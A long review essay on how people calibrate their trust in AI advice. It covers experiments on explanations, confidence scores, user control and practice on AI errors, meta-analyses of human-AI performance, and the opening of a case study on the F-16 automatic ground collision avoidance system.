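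On some questions, a team agreed on an answer before it saw the AIs' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The players alone were right 43% of the time, and an AI teammate chosen at random was right 59% of the time. The final answers were right 82% of the time, more than the 78% a team would have scored by always picking the better of its two AIs. Teams swapped a right answer for the AI's wrong one in only 1.7% of cases. When they started out wrong, they failed to take a right answer from the AI in 3.9% of cases. Buçinca and colleagues also used answering first as one of their methods to make people think. It may have helped here, but the study had no comparison group that skipped this step.

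When teams had no answer or little confidence in theirs, they adopted an AI teammate's answer 96% of the time. This was a sensible choice, since the AI was right in 73% of those cases and the players had nothing better, though it resembles the "cognitive surrender" that two Wharton academics have described. Teams also learned which AI to follow when the two AIs disagreed, picking the right one in 27% of cases at first and rising to 75% over the rounds.

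The AIs' confidence scores were a poor guide to the right answer. When a team used the scores to choose an answer, it was right 52% of the time. Different people had built the AIs, so their scores were not comparable. In one case, players had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other answered nitrogen, which was correct, with 87%. The players had already said nitrogen and kept that answer.

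An AI's agreement with a team's answer influenced the team much more than confidence did. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team kept the wrong answer 64.5% of the time. This is a kind of automation bias, but the players were also favouring their own first guess.

Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. The best predictors of whether an AI was right were a language model's ratings of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question and how coherent its reasoning was. But players' choices more closely tracked surface features, such as quotation marks and similar wording, that were weak predictors of correctness. Citing evidence was the only feature that predicted both correctness and players' choices. Gor and colleagues did not assign explanations at random,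 so stronger agents may have both written better explanations and been right more often.

On other questions, an AI could answer by itself before anyone had seen its answer. Teams could prevent this by muting the AI, and usually did so after it had made mistakes. When one AI guessed "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence and the answer was Christ, its team immediately asked to mute it. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs on, but 73% of the muting decisions came later than the best moment. Like the operators of the simulated milk plant, the teams adjusted their trust after a delay.

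### Where the added information helped

The clearest gain came from ChatGPT-5's reasons on law questions, where a reader can compare each reason with the text of the question. The trivia players' use of quoted clues and people's success in finding planted mistakes in plain steps also fit the idea that explanations help when readers can check them. Documents on the screen seem to have helped with fact-checking, but confirming this would require a comparison with a group that had no documents. Written reasons brought no such gain on visual puzzles. Probabilities may have helped there, but they came from a network built for the purpose, and ChatGPT-5's own probabilities were useless on law questions.

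The advice to show a confidence score first assumes that developers have checked the score against past results. A percentage that a chatbot writes on request has usually not been checked this way. Until someone tests that percentage on the task in question, it is safer to show a cited passage that the user can read on the same screen.

These results may not hold for later models, more because of the error rates in the experiments than because of the models' age. Cohen's team picked items so that the AI was wrong on 40% of them, and Warren's team picked items so that it was wrong on half. A current model would get far more of such questions right, and people who have read many correct explanations in a row may stop comparing them with the evidence, as participants in the flight simulation stopped catching faults. Testing that would take an experiment in which the AI is rarely wrong and each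 person answers hundreds of questions.

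## Experiments on giving users control, practice and a part in testing

A user who gets an explanation still only judges an answer the system has already produced. Researchers have also tried user involvement, which means letting people who will use a system adjust its answers, choose what it takes into account, practise on its errors, or help design and test it. People say they want to be involved. Zysk and colleagues cite a 2024 Salesforce survey on what would increase people's trust in AI. Transparency came first at 42%, followed by human checks on the outputs at 35% and more user control at 32%.

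Many experiments on involvement measure whether trust or use went up, and fewer check whether it went up in the right cases.

### Adjusting the system's answers

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had shown that people lose faith in an algorithm once they see it err. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), they tested whether people would keep using one if they could change its forecasts. In the first study, 288 people in a university laboratory used nine facts about each of 20 real high-school students to predict how the students had ranked on a standardized maths test. They knew that a statistical model using the same facts was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and they could earn up to $5 for accuracy.

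One group had to use either the model's forecasts unchanged for all 20 students or only their own, and 32% chose the model. In a second group, anyone who chose the model could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 76% chose it. In a third, anyone who chose the model could change ten of the 20 forecasts by any amount, and 73% chose it. Both groups that could make changes had smaller errors and earned more than the group that couldn't.

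The second study, with 816 people online, varied how much people could change the model's forecasts. When they couldn't change them at all, 47% chose the model. When they could change them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% chose it. On average, people changed forecasts by 5.0, 2.6 and 1.3 percentiles, less than the limits allowed. A change of two percentiles does almost nothing for a forecast that is off by 17.5, so expecting to fix the model's mistakes can't be why most of these people chose it.

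A third study, again online, had two rounds of ten forecasts. In the first round, the researchers randomly assigned people to use the model's forecasts unchanged, to adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, or to adjust them freely. Everyone then learned their average error and picked a method for the second round. More than 80% of every group chose to use the model in some way, although they now knew from experience that it made errors. The table shows how far off people were in the second round.

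| Method chosen for the second round | Average error in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model's forecasts, adjusted by up to 10 | 17.90 |
| Model's forecasts, unchanged | 18.20 |
| Model's forecasts, adjusted freely | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts only | 24.50 |

People chose these methods themselves, so better forecasters may have favoured some of them. The first round doesn't have that problem, and its results were similar. People who could adjust the forecasts freely made larger errors than people who had to use them unchanged, and people with the 10-percentile limit did no better than those who couldn't adjust at all. Those who could adjust were still more satisfied with their method.

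The adjustments give no evidence that people could tell which forecasts were wrong. Accuracy improved in the first two studies because more people used a model that forecast better than they did. A rough calculation shows how much this depends on the model being good. Suppose one party's forecasts are off by 18 percentiles and the other's by 24.5, and that adjustments make no difference.

| Average error if | 32% choose the model | 76% choose the model |
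|---|---|---|
| The model is the better forecaster | 22.4 | 19.6 |
| The people are the better forecasters | 20.1 | 22.9 |

The same rise in use lowers error by nearly 3 percentiles in the first case and raises it by nearly 3 in the second. Dietvorst's team did not test a model that was worse than the participants, and they say people might not accept one that was much worse. Their results are good evidence that a little control reduces under-reliance on a good model, but it may also encourage people to use a bad one.

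Limits on adjustment also have a drawback. Dietvorst and colleagues note that forecasters with important information that the algorithm lacks may do better if they can make large changes. If a teacher knows that a student was ill on the day of the test, and the student's true rank is 40 percentiles below the forecast, a limit of 10 percentiles leaves an error of 30. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) cites a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha at a car-parts retailer, where merchants overrode demand forecasts. The overrides helped in some cases and hurt in others, as one would expect if merchants sometimes have information that the forecast lacks.

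Control worked better for the trivia teams that muted their AI teammates than for the people predicting test scores. The teams found out as they played which answers the AI had got wrong, while the people predicting scores learned only their average error over ten students. Adjusting probably can't improve resolution without feedback on individual cases.

### Do people favour what they helped make?

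People tend to overvalue things they have built, which marketing researchers call the IKEA effect. In one experiment, people offered more money for storage boxes they had assembled themselves than for identical ready-made ones. If the same thing happens with algorithms, involving users will raise their trust in good and bad systems alike.

It doesn't explain the first two forecasting studies very well, because participants chose the model before they had adjusted anything. They may have looked forward to making it their own, but then a 10-percentile limit on adjustments should have attracted more people than a 2-percentile limit.

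Another experiment, with 2,014 people, offered some of them forecasts from an earlier participant with no special expertise instead of an algorithm's. The option to adjust the forecasts raised the share who chose them by about the same amount in both cases, from 21% to 41% for the other person's and from 46% to 69% for the algorithm's. Dietvorst and colleagues think that people want some say over any source they expect to make mistakes. The results are consistent with that, but ownership could also explain them, since someone who adjusts another person's forecast has also had a hand in it.

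The third study is the better test, because participants had already worked with the forecasts when they gave their opinions. People who had adjusted the forecasts in the first round had more confidence in the model, relative to themselves, than people who had not been allowed to. In the second round, 30% of them chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had used it unchanged in the first. The IKEA effect could explain their confidence but not easily this choice, since people attached to their own adjustments should want to keep making them. The study also allows a simpler explanation. People who had to use the model unchanged made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they got no feedback on how badly they would have done.

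Whatever led people to think more highly of the model, they were right to, since those who relied on their own forecasts did much worse. To separate the effect of ownership from that of learning, researchers would have to let people adjust a model that forecasts worse than they do. If those people also came to rate the model more highly, they would be favouring what they had helped make.

### Choosing inputs and criteria

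Users can also choose which data a system uses or how it weighs different goals before it produces an answer. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) summarizes research on forecasters who could choose the statistical model and its settings. These forecasters were more satisfied and made fewer changes to the forecasts afterwards. They didn't always pick the best model, but they were often good at avoiding the worst ones, which is modest evidence that they had some ability to recognize a bad model.

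Spare parts planning shows why criteria matter. Planners often have to choose between stocking one of a part and stocking none. In an abstract for the *AdONE Seminar* at the Technical University of Munich, Jan Fransoo of Tilburg University describes planners at a manufacturer that already used advanced algorithms for these decisions. The planners changed 24% of the stock levels that the algorithms set. Fransoo and his co-researchers estimated what costs would explain those changes, and found that the planners acted as if running out of a part were substantially worse than the algorithms assumed.

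Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone will need a certain part. Stocking it costs 60 if nobody needs it, and not having it when someone does costs 1,000. The expected cost is 57 with the part in stock (95% of 60) and 50 without it (5% of 1,000), so the algorithm doesn't stock it. A planner who thinks a shortage costs 2,000 puts the expected cost of not stocking it at 100, so she orders the part. She may trust the algorithm's 5% completely, in which case a researcher would be wrong to count her override as distrust, and a manager would be wrong to try to fix it by explaining the forecast.

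If the planner could enter her own cost of a shortage, the tool's recommendations would match her judgment more often, and the remaining overrides would be a better measure of whether she trusted its predictions. But her figure could be wrong. Planners may get the blame when a missing part stops a machine and hear nothing about parts that sit unused, so she may set the cost of a shortage too high, and the tool would build that bias into every order.

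Hinrichs, Bui and Schneegass (2024), in *Exploring the Effects of User Input and Decision Criteria Control on Trust*, studied this kind of control in a decision-support tool for managing spare parts. Trust is hard to interpret here because a planner who has set the criteria herself should accept more of the tool's recommendations, which now serve her goals, even if its demand forecasts are no better. To find out whether her trust has become more accurate, researchers would need to compare it with how often those forecasts are right.

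*Empowering Trust* (2025) has the same problem. Its 197 participants used an online decision-making system, and those who could customize its settings rated it as more transparent and fairer. Participants also answered questions about control, trust and intention to use the system, but all these measures are self-reported. Users who can change a system's settings may feel that they understand it without being any better at spotting its errors.

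Having a choice can make people more willing to accept an algorithm's recommendations, even when some of the options are less suitable. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, a working paper on letting people take part in designing an algorithm, cites a finding about hotel recommendations. People accepted them more readily when the algorithm included some less suitable rooms and let them pick than when it offered only rooms that matched their earlier searches and purchases.

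### Practising on the system's errors

Practice targets resolution more directly than other forms of involvement, because the user sees both right and wrong answers and can learn to tell them apart. In 2019 Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied how people learn a model's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Online workers played a game in which they decided whether objects on a production line were defective, with advice from a simulated AI and feedback on the results. They more easily learned when to override the AI if its errors followed a simple rule, and if it failed every time the rule applied instead of only sometimes.

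What people learn this way can go out of date. Bansal's team also found that an update could make a model more accurate but the people working with it less accurate, because the new model failed on cases the old one got right. In an invented example with 100 cases, the old model fails on all 20 of type A and is right on the other 80. Its user has learned this, so she decides type A herself and gets 18 right, for a joint score of 98. An update then fixes type A but makes the model fail on all 10 cases of type B, which raises its own score from 80 to 90. The user still decides type A herself and accepts every wrong answer on type B, so the joint score falls to 88. Her trust was well calibrated until the system changed, and commercial AI products change often.

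In 2022, Hussein Mozannar and colleagues published a method for choosing a small set of practice examples that show people when to rely on a model and when not to. Participants answered questions that required combining several facts, and used the examples to write their own guidelines for when to defer to the model. Those who drew the right lessons from the examples did better afterwards, but they may have been better at the task to begin with, so the benefit of the training is less certain.

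He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, tried a more active kind of practice, in which people debug the AI. They asked 234 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. An AI gave its answer and highlighted the ten words that influenced it most. It was right on eight reviews out of ten, but participants didn't know that.

After the first ten reviews, three of the four groups practised on eight more. They corrected highlights that seemed misleading and judged whether the AI's answer was wrong, then learned whether they had been right and which highlights they had missed. The fourth group did the same eight reviews as ordinary questions without feedback. Everyone then judged ten final reviews. The researchers expected the practice to help people rely on the AI in the right cases, but the opposite happened in the three groups that practised.

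| | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer right | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI when they were wrong and it was right | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

People became more reluctant to take the AI's advice without getting any better at rejecting its mistakes. He and colleagues suspect that seeing the AI's weaknesses early put them off. In the group that practised on the AI's worst answers first, the rate of switching to right advice fell from 43% to 29%, which fits this explanation, but differences between the three orders of practice were not significant. The change from the first ten reviews to the last ten also did not differ significantly across the four groups, one of which had no practice. Some of the decline may therefore be due to tiredness, as the session took 51 minutes on average.

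The design of the practice probably didn't help. The AI was wrong on half of the eight practice reviews, compared with a fifth of the others, so anyone who took the practice reviews as a fair sample would have concluded that the AI was no better than chance. Practice on errors has to include many of them, so a trainer has to tell people separately how often they happen in normal use. Participants had already underestimated the AI, guessing that it was right on about six reviews in ten, and this hardly changed after practice.

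The feedback also may not have taught participants which reviews the AI would get wrong. It showed them where the AI's highlights departed from written guidelines for spotting fake reviews, which He's team had used to decide which highlights were correct. And people are hardly better than chance at spotting fake reviews without help, as Lai and Tan's experiment showed. In Bansal's game, a simple rule separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. If no such pattern exists, or people can't see it, practice mainly teaches them that the AI makes mistakes, and they trust all of its answers less.

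### Exploring a system's limits

Robert Hoffman and Gary Klein, psychologists who study expertise, have long argued that people should learn about an intelligent system by trying it out. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021), a review they wrote with Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, recommends that users try a tool, watch it succeed and fail, and learn the limits of what it can do. It treats justified mistrust as good a result as justified trust, because both help a user decide which tasks to give the system. It also recommends that users criticize a system's answers and explain them to themselves, which education research has found helps people learn.

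Exploring a system can leave users unaware of its failures and too confident in their understanding of it. Mueller and colleagues warn that examples must be chosen to show where a category or decision changes, and that random ones may not help at all. If a system fails on 2% of the questions a user thinks of asking, she has a 36% chance of seeing no failures in 50 questions. They also mention the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand complex things. A user who has seen 50 good answers may be more confident than one who never explored, but know no more about the system's failures.

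Klein's team developed these ideas into a set of tools called AIQ (Artificial Intelligence Quotient). ShadowBox's *AIQ* (2021), an announcement by the training company he works with, described a tutorial to help users understand an AI system before they start, scales for measuring how explainable a system is, and a scorecard for developers. ShadowBox's later page, *Artificial Intelligence*, adds a matrix in which a team fills in how the system works, how it fails, how to make it work, and how the user gets confused. The tutorial covers common errors and the workarounds that experienced users have found. Many people, for example, know how to use machine translation but have little idea why it makes mistakes.

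The highest level of the scorecard is for systems that identify the reasons for their failures and let users manipulate them and see how the output changes. ShadowBox says it has no real-world examples of this. The first of the company's four goals for its services is to increase the rate of AI adoption. That makes sense for good tools that people reject, but adoption would also rise if users came to trust a poor tool. To show that AIQ calibrates trust, the company would have to measure something other than adoption.

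Linja (2023), in *Explicit Rule Learning*, used a more suitable measure for tutorials of this kind by asking participants to predict what the system would do in new cases. In four studies people learned about a system that reads handwritten digits, and in a fifth about Tesla's Full Self-Driving. The training used cards, each with a rule about the system's behaviour, followed by practice with feedback. The Tesla cards drew partly on problems that drivers had reported on social media. Someone who can predict a failure knows something about the system's limits, whereas a high or low trust rating could have many causes. Linja also asked the Tesla participants to rate their trust before the training, after it and after the test, so the ratings can be compared with the predictions.

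### Taking part in design and testing

Users can also help decide what a system should do. In 2019 Min Kyung Lee and colleagues described WeBuildAI, a method they used with a non-profit organization that delivers donated food. The algorithm had to choose which recipient organization got each donation, weighing need against the distance volunteers had to drive. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each helped build a model of their own preferences, and the algorithm counted each model's output as a vote on where a donation should go.

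Participants felt confident that the models represented their views. The researchers also reported that the process made the resulting allocation fairer, taught participants about algorithms, and revealed inconsistencies in how staff had previously made decisions. Unlike people who adjust a finished model, these users changed what the system did, so if they trusted it more afterwards, some of that trust was justified.

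It is hard to say how much of this trust was earned. The project was a case study, with no randomly assigned comparison group that received the same algorithm without helping to build it. Participants could have favoured the algorithm because it was better or because they had taken part. There is also no correct answer to which charity should get a donation, so trust can be calibrated in the strict sense only for the parts that someone can check, such as the system's distance estimates. People who take part can reasonably trust the algorithm to follow their shared priorities, but taking part gives them no reason to trust its data.

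None of these researchers randomly assigned some users to take part in a system's formal testing and then compared their reliance with that of other users. The debugging experiment by He comes closest, but its participants practised for a few minutes on a system that stayed the same whatever they found. In real testing, developers can fix the system in response to users' findings. Testers also see many more failures, under conditions chosen for the purpose. Test pilots have had this role in the development of automatic systems for fighter aircraft, but they are chosen for their skill and experience, so comparing them with other pilots couldn't show what they learned from the testing itself.

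A hospital could run the missing experiment when it buys a diagnostic system. It could randomly choose which doctors join the acceptance tests and give the others the same test results in writing. Some months later, it could show both groups the same past cases, including some the system gets wrong, and count how often each group follows the system when it is right and when it is wrong. If the doctors who joined the tests followed it more often in both situations, taking part would only have made them more trusting.

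## What questionnaires and meta-analyses show

Each of these experiments tested one or a few systems on one group of people, and their results often disagree. A meta-analysis pools many experiments to estimate an average effect and how much it varies. Questionnaires can reach people and systems that laboratory experiments can't, but they record only what people say about their trust. How much we can learn about calibration from either method depends on what the researchers measured.

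### Rating scales

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask people about it. The Ulm researchers asked drivers for a single rating from 1 to 7 after each overtaking manoeuvre. Other researchers use a set of statements, so that one misunderstood question matters less. One of the most widely used sets, the scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, has 12 statements about a system, which people rate from 1 to 7. Five express distrust, for instance that the system is deceptive, and most of the others express confidence, for instance that it is reliable. Researchers often reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12 into one score.

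A single trust score for a whole system can't show resolution. A radiologist who trusts a system on clear scans and doubts it on blurred ones might give it a 5 out of 7, and so might a colleague who trusts it equally on both. The score also can't be compared directly with the system's performance, so nobody can say whether a 5 is too much trust in a system that is right 80% of the time. Asking people to estimate the system's accuracy solves the second problem, and asking them about each case solves the first. The study of skin lesions did both, but most questionnaires do neither.

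### Comparing reliance with correctness

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Eight of the studies counted how often people agreed with the AI, and eight counted how often they switched to its answer. Neither measure depends on whether the AI was right.

Ten of the studies took a newer approach, which Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, with two measures that do depend on it. Relative AI reliance covers the cases in which a person is wrong at first and the AI is right, and gives the share in which she switches to the right answer. Relative self-reliance covers the cases in which she is right at first and the AI is wrong, and gives the share in which she keeps her answer. (He and colleagues used both in their debugging experiment.)

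The hundred-question example, in which the system alone scores 80, shows what the older measures miss. The table compares two users who both follow the system in 24 of the 30 disagreements, one picking the 24 at random and the other picking them as well as possible.

| Measure | Picks at random | Picks as well as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer agrees with the system's | 94% | 94% |
| Switches to the system's answer after disagreeing | 80% | 80% |
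| Gives the system's answer when it is wrong | 90% | 70% |
| Relative AI reliance | 80% | 100% |
| Relative self-reliance | 20% | 60% |
| Score out of 100 | 78 | 86 |

Agreement and switching are the same for both users, although one does better than the system and the other does worse. The third row shows over-reliance as many studies count it. It is high even for the better user, who already had the same wrong answer as the system on ten questions. Relative self-reliance excludes those questions.

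The newer measures still don't show whether a user did better than the system alone. Here the score is 60 + 20 × relative AI reliance + 10 × relative self-reliance, so a reader can't calculate it from the two percentages without also knowing the 20 and the 10.

They also require the user to answer first. Twenty of the 22 studies had people decide before seeing the advice in at least some of their experiments. Answering first can itself reduce over-reliance, so these studies may find less of it than would occur in ordinary use, where the advice often appears straight away.

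### Why trust scores and reliance diverge

Most studies in the review collected ratings of trust, confidence or usefulness as well as counts of behaviour. Raees and Papangelis found that such ratings do not necessarily predict reliance any better. A rating sums up an overall impression, while reliance is a decision about each case. People may also have to use a system they don't trust.

Agreement can mislead the user too. In the example of the hundred questions, the system and the user give the same answer on 70. If she never learns the right answers, she may take those 70 as evidence that the system is good and rate it highly, even though both are wrong on ten of them. Her high rating would then reflect how similar the system's judgement is to her own, and would not help her decide whose answer to trust when they differ.

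The evidence for the newer measures is narrow. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited people without expertise in the task, and seven simulated the AI instead of building one. Most measured reliance in a single session. The measures suit yes-or-no questions better than the work people now give to language models. Someone who asks for a draft letter, keeps two paragraphs and rewrites the third has neither accepted nor rejected the advice, and there is no single correct letter to compare the result with.

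### Pooled effects on performance

Meta-analyses combine experiments that used different tasks by expressing each result as a standardized difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If the typical spread in accuracy is 10 percentage points, a standardized difference of 0.5 means the groups' averages differ by 5 points.

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, ran the most direct test of whether explanations help. From 393 articles, they kept nine that measured accuracy on classification tasks and assigned different people to each condition. Eleven comparisons, with 999 observations, compared people who saw an AI's answer and an explanation with people who saw only the answer. Explanations raised accuracy by an average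 of 0.07 standard deviations, which is less than one point on a task where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. The 95% interval ran from −0.15 to 0.30, so the result is compatible with a small loss, no effect or a modest gain.

The effect also varied between experiments. Schemmer's team calculated a prediction interval of −0.59 to 0.74, the range in which the true effect in another such experiment would probably fall. On the same task, that ranges from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 7. A designer who adds an explanation therefore can't count on the average effect and has to test the explanation. The analysis also treated confidence scores as a kind of explanation, although the two had different effects in some of the individual experiments.

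The same paper reports that people with explained AI outperformed people working alone by 0.59. This much larger figure includes the benefit of the AI's answer, so it can't be credited to the explanation. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) also compared explained AI support with unaided decisions, using data from 4,589 participants, so that comparison has the same limit.

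Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 to test whether people and AI together outperform the better of the two working alone. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers asked this question about generative AI, which produces text, images or code. AI agents screened and read 420 papers and extracted the data.

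| Analysis | Comparison | Effects pooled | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | Explained AI against the AI's answer only | 11 | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | Explained AI against people alone | 33 | 0.59 | 0.39 to 0.79 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | People with AI against people alone | 370 | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | People with AI against the better of the two | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
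| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | People with AI against people alone | 1,955 | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | People with AI against the better of the two | 171 | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

AI helped people in both periods, but on average people using AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 effects in *AutoAnalysis* come from experiments that also measured the AI by itself, so for the rest we can't tell whether people using the AI did better or worse than the AI would have done without them.

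The loss depends on which of the two is better. In the 2024 analysis, combinations beat both when people were better than the AI (0.46) and fell short when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro's team suggests that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Part of the difference may simply arise because a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and a person who ignores the AI gets the score she would have got alone. She then matches the better of the two if she is better than the AI, but otherwise falls short by the whole gap, which is 10 points in the example of the hundred questions. The average therefore depends on how often researchers happened to pick tasks at which their AI beat their participants.

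### What the averages say about explanations

In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed how well people did with AI. They advise researchers to focus less on both and to study how people and AI divide the work. The finding on explanations agrees with Schemmer's, but the one on confidence scores seems to conflict with the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people who saw the scores did better than both the model and people working alone.

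The conflict is smaller than it looks because the analysis compared experiments that used confidence scores with other experiments that didn't, and these also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. If the experiments with scores had harder tasks, the scores could help in each one and the analysis could still show no effect. The average also combines good and bad designs, and about 98% of the variation between results was more than chance differences between samples would produce. An explanation that exposes a wrong answer, like the maze path, could cancel out one that distracts people from noticing that an apartment is strange.

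By contrast, *AutoAnalysis* found that, among experiments with generative AI, gains over people working alone were larger when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This fits the result on the law-school questions, where ChatGPT-5's written reasons helped readers. But Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory, because they tested many features one at a time and didn't correct for the number of tests. Stronger AI also produces larger gains over people alone, so explanations would look helpful if the experiments that included them also used better systems. The paper reports no such advantage for explanations when people working with AI are compared with the better of the person or the AI alone.

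The pipeline can also make mistakes that a human team would not. An agent built on a model from another company rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on which abstracts to keep and 83% of those on which papers to include, and found no errors in the extracted means, standard deviations and sample sizes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone did their own small checks and say that larger independent ones are needed. In both of their analyses, smaller experiments showed larger gains over people alone, a pattern that appears when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The true gains may therefore be lower than 0.64 and 0.53.

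None of these averages measures calibration. A team can score below the AI because people rejected its right answers, accepted its wrong ones when they knew better, or both. Average final scores don't separate these causes, so designers can't use them to determine whether users need more trust, less trust or better-placed trust.

### More trust without better decisions

The evidence on explanations and trust looks more favourable. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024, mostly of non-generative AI. They found a correlation of 0.196 (interval 0.174 to 0.218) between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. The link is reliable but weak, with explainability accounting for about 4% of the variation in trust (the square of the correlation).

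The correlation can be roughly converted to the scale used for effects on performance. If half the people in an experiment see explanations and half don't, a correlation of 0.2 means that trust is about 0.4 standard deviations higher among those who see them, or half a point on a typical seven-point scale. Schemmer's estimate for accuracy, 0.07, is about a sixth as large. The ratio is only a guide because the two analyses cover different studies, but their results don't contradict each other.

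An explanation can make people follow a system more often without helping them choose when to follow it, as in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. People's scores then rise if the system is better than they are and fall if it is worse, but a questionnaire would record the same increase in trust in both cases.

Some of the correlation may not come from explanations. Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust with questionnaires. Where the same people also rated how well they understood the system, those who liked it probably rated both their trust and their understanding highly. A correlation can't show whether understanding led to trust, trust made people feel they understood, or good results produced both.

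Atf and Lewis also distinguish "trust enforcement", which means presenting selected facts to make people trust a system, from "trust empowerment", which means giving people all the relevant information and letting them decide. They counted both as trust. The difference matters for calibration, because a company that shows only its system's successes will raise trust most where it hides the most failures.

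In one reported case, explanations mattered less than who gave them. Residents of a Vienna district helped create a digital platform that showed their carbon footprints. They valued the detailed account of the data and calculations, but it hardly changed whether they intended to use the platform. They trusted the platform mostly because they believed researchers had made it, rather than a for-profit company.

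### People who build systems and people subject to them

Questionnaires usually ask the person who uses a system. For *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) instead interviewed seven people who develop AI systems or manage their development, and seven people who had been subject to a decision made with AI. In the second group, five had applied for jobs, one for a loan and one for access to services.

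Several of the developers distinguished trust from reliance much as Lee and See do. One pointed out that a user may follow a system's recommendations because she has no alternative. Another said that as long as people use the system and few complain, "we can consider that trust is not broken". This rule is practical for a company, but it would miss both the mill workers who used screens they distrusted and the officers of the Royal Majesty, who had no complaints about their GPS.

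Both groups said their trust depended more on people than on features of the system. Developers thought that clients who trusted the development team would trust its product before it existed, and that users would follow the opinions of other users. One job applicant said Elon Musk's admirers trust his products because they like him. Many of those interviewed thought certification would help, but several said it depended on who issued the certificate. A maker's reputation is reasonable evidence about a system if it comes from good earlier products, but a reputation that comes from media appearances can raise trust in a bad system as easily as in a good one.

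The developers disagreed about explanations. Three thought that explaining a recommendation helps people judge its quality. One replied that people trust planes and cars without knowing how they work, and another, who worked on explainable AI, said that the latest methods were often too complex for ordinary people to understand. One of the job applicants, who had been on the receiving end of the decision, doubted that users would have time to check explanations, because anyone who could go through them properly "would have made the decision themselves in the first place".

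Both groups wanted more interactive systems. Developers wanted users to be able to explore a recommendation and ask for more detail, while the people subject to decisions wanted to negotiate, correct a misreading or point out something the system had missed. Some of these people felt that the system had treated them as statistics.

Fourteen interviews can show what reasons people give for trusting a system, but not how common those reasons are or whether they affect what people do. Vereschak's team recruited partly through friends and colleagues, and four of the seven people subject to decisions worked in computing or engineering. People also can't always report what influenced them. For example, the participants who trusted a confident wrong answer in an experiment would probably not have listed its fluent wording as a reason.

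The interviews show a gap in how researchers measure reliance. A job applicant gets no advice to follow or override. She sees a single outcome, often without learning whether it was right or whom the company hired instead, so she has almost nothing to calibrate her trust against. If she rated the system from 1 to 7, her rating would mostly reflect whether she got the job. It would be more useful to ask whether she could find a mistake in her case and get someone to correct it.

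## A case study of fighter pilots and automatic ground collision avoidance

F-16 pilots can learn far more about their jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) than job applicants can learn about the software that rejected them. Auto-GCAS takes control when the jet is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in 2014. Researchers questioned test pilots and engineers who had worked on the system before then, and later questioned pilots in ordinary squadrons, so their studies follow trust in one system from testing into service.

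Automatic ground collision avoidance is meant to prevent crashes that aviation safety experts call "controlled flight into terrain". In these crashes, the pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground because she is disoriented, absorbed in another task, or unconscious from the force of a hard turn. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to these crashes.

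### How the system works

Niedober, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe how the collision avoidance system works. The navigation system locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map. The software projects the aircraft's path and uses the map to build a profile of the ground the aircraft could meet, given its position and current manoeuvre. It then compares the path with the profile. If a collision is imminent, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity), and returns control to the pilot as soon as the danger has passed.

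The system works without any action from the pilot. In January and July 2020, two pilots passed out over a training range in Nevada, and the system pulled their jets up from about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. Both woke during the pull-up and helped with the recovery, the Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science. A conscious pilot can override the system, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which developed it with NASA and the Air Force. Pilots can also switch it off.

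### Why pilots might switch it off

Many fighter pilots disliked Auto-GCAS at first, according to Joseph Lyons, an Air Force researcher who has studied trust in the system for years (Giardina, 2016, *Performance wing team researches human-machine trust*). One might expect this, since pilots learn to rely on themselves and to make life-or-death decisions in seconds, and the system takes control of the aircraft from them.

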